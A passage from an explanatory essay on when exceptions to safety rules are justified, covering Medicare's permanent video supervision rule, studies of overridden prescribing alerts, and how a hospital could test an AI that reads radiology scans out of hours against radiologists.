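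Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, pays for services such as cardiac rehabilitation only if a doctor or another qualified practitioner directly supervises them. Before the pandemic, the supervisor generally had to be on site and immediately available. During the pandemic, Medicare let supervisors be available by live video instead. CCHP (2025), a telehealth policy center, describes the earlier permissions as limited and temporary, but Medicare extended them through December 31, 2025. The change became permanent the next day, according to Reed Smith's *CMS makes permanent virtual direct supervision for diagnostic tests* (2025).

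The new rule is narrower than "supervision from anywhere". According to the *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a phone call without video does not count as supervision. CMS also excluded operations whose Medicare payment covers 10 or 90 days of follow-up care. The public could comment before CMS decided, and anyone can read what the rule permits, whereas corridor care in England became routine without a comparable decision.

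The evidence is harder to assess. Venable's *Permanent Changes to the CMS Definition of Physician Direct Supervision* (2026) lists the aims as modernizing supervision, improving access and easing workforce constraints while keeping patients safe. These aims are sensible, particularly for a clinic with no second doctor nearby. To find out whether patients are as safe with remote supervision, one would compare similar patients whose supervisor was either in the building or on a screen. In cardiac rehabilitation, for instance, a useful measure would be how long a patient who collapses waits for a doctor's hands-on help.

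CMS was more explicit about a related exception that let doctors supervise trainees by video. It had not proposed to keep allowing this in all teaching settings. After public commenters pointed out how far the practice had been "integrated into clinical practice", CMS made part of the exception permanent, covering only virtual visits in which the patient, the trainee and the supervising doctor are all in separate places.

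Widespread use is relevant because it shows that many doctors found the arrangement workable and that ending it would be disruptive. But it is weak evidence of safety, since doctors would also have adopted a convenient arrangement that was slightly more dangerous. Each extension of the temporary rule gave clinics more time to build their schedules around video, which strengthened the argument for keeping the rule whether or not patients did as well as they would have in person. An agency that expects to extend an exception should start the safety comparison with the first extension, while it can still easily end the exception.

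### When routine use shows that the base rule was too strict

Frequent exceptions are evidence against a base rule only if independent reviewers find that most of them were right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* includes a study of dose warnings in prescribing software, in which doctors dismissed 93% of the warnings and reviewers judged 88.8% of those dismissals appropriate. By that judgment, doctors were right to dismiss about 83 of every 100 warnings, which is strong evidence that the software warned too often.

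But abolishing the warnings would be a mistake. If the seven warnings that doctors heeded were all correct, about 17 of every 100 deserved attention, and doctors dismissed ten of those. A better rule would warn less often and lead doctors to heed more of the 17. For warnings about drugs for older patients, reviewers across studies judged only 14% to 57% of dismissals appropriate, so frequent dismissals are a much weaker argument for dropping that rule.

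A lack of recorded harm does not settle the question either. In *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, Grissinger analyzed 583 Pennsylvania error reports from 2013 and 2014 that mentioned overrides, 449 of which involved medicine cabinets. A small hospital with 2.8 overrides a day would make about 2,000 in two years, so the state's hospitals together must have made far more. Either errors were rare or staff seldom reported them, and the reports alone can't show which.

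Results from an exception for absent staff are more likely to apply to other cases than results from an exception that staff choose to use. Whether two radiologists answer the phone has little to do with what is on a scan, except on a night with a major accident, so the scans that the AI releases alone should resemble the others. Nurses, however, choose when to override a medicine cabinet. If they do so mostly for drugs they know well, their good results may not apply to other drugs.

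The hypothetical hospital can get better evidence without using its exception. It could have the AI write a report on every out-of-hours scan while a radiologist reads the scan as usual, and ask a second radiologist to settle any disagreement. Patients would still get a radiologist's report. Mistakes that the AI and the first radiologist both make would go unnoticed, but they would not affect the difference between their error rates.

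Suppose the AI and the radiologists each miss something serious in 0.5% of scans, and their misses are independent. The board wants to rule out that the AI's miss rate is more than 0.25 percentage points higher than the radiologists'. For an 80% chance of doing so with the usual 95% confidence interval, the hospital would need about 12,500 scans. Collecting them would take just over six months at 2,000 scans a month, but more than ten years under the exception, even at 100 uses a month.

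If the AI passes, the board could let it routinely release some kinds of report on its own, with radiologists rereading a random sample. The board should first compare that rule with the cost and benefit of adding a third on-call radiologist. The AI could match a radiologist working alone and still miss things that the AI and a radiologist would catch together.
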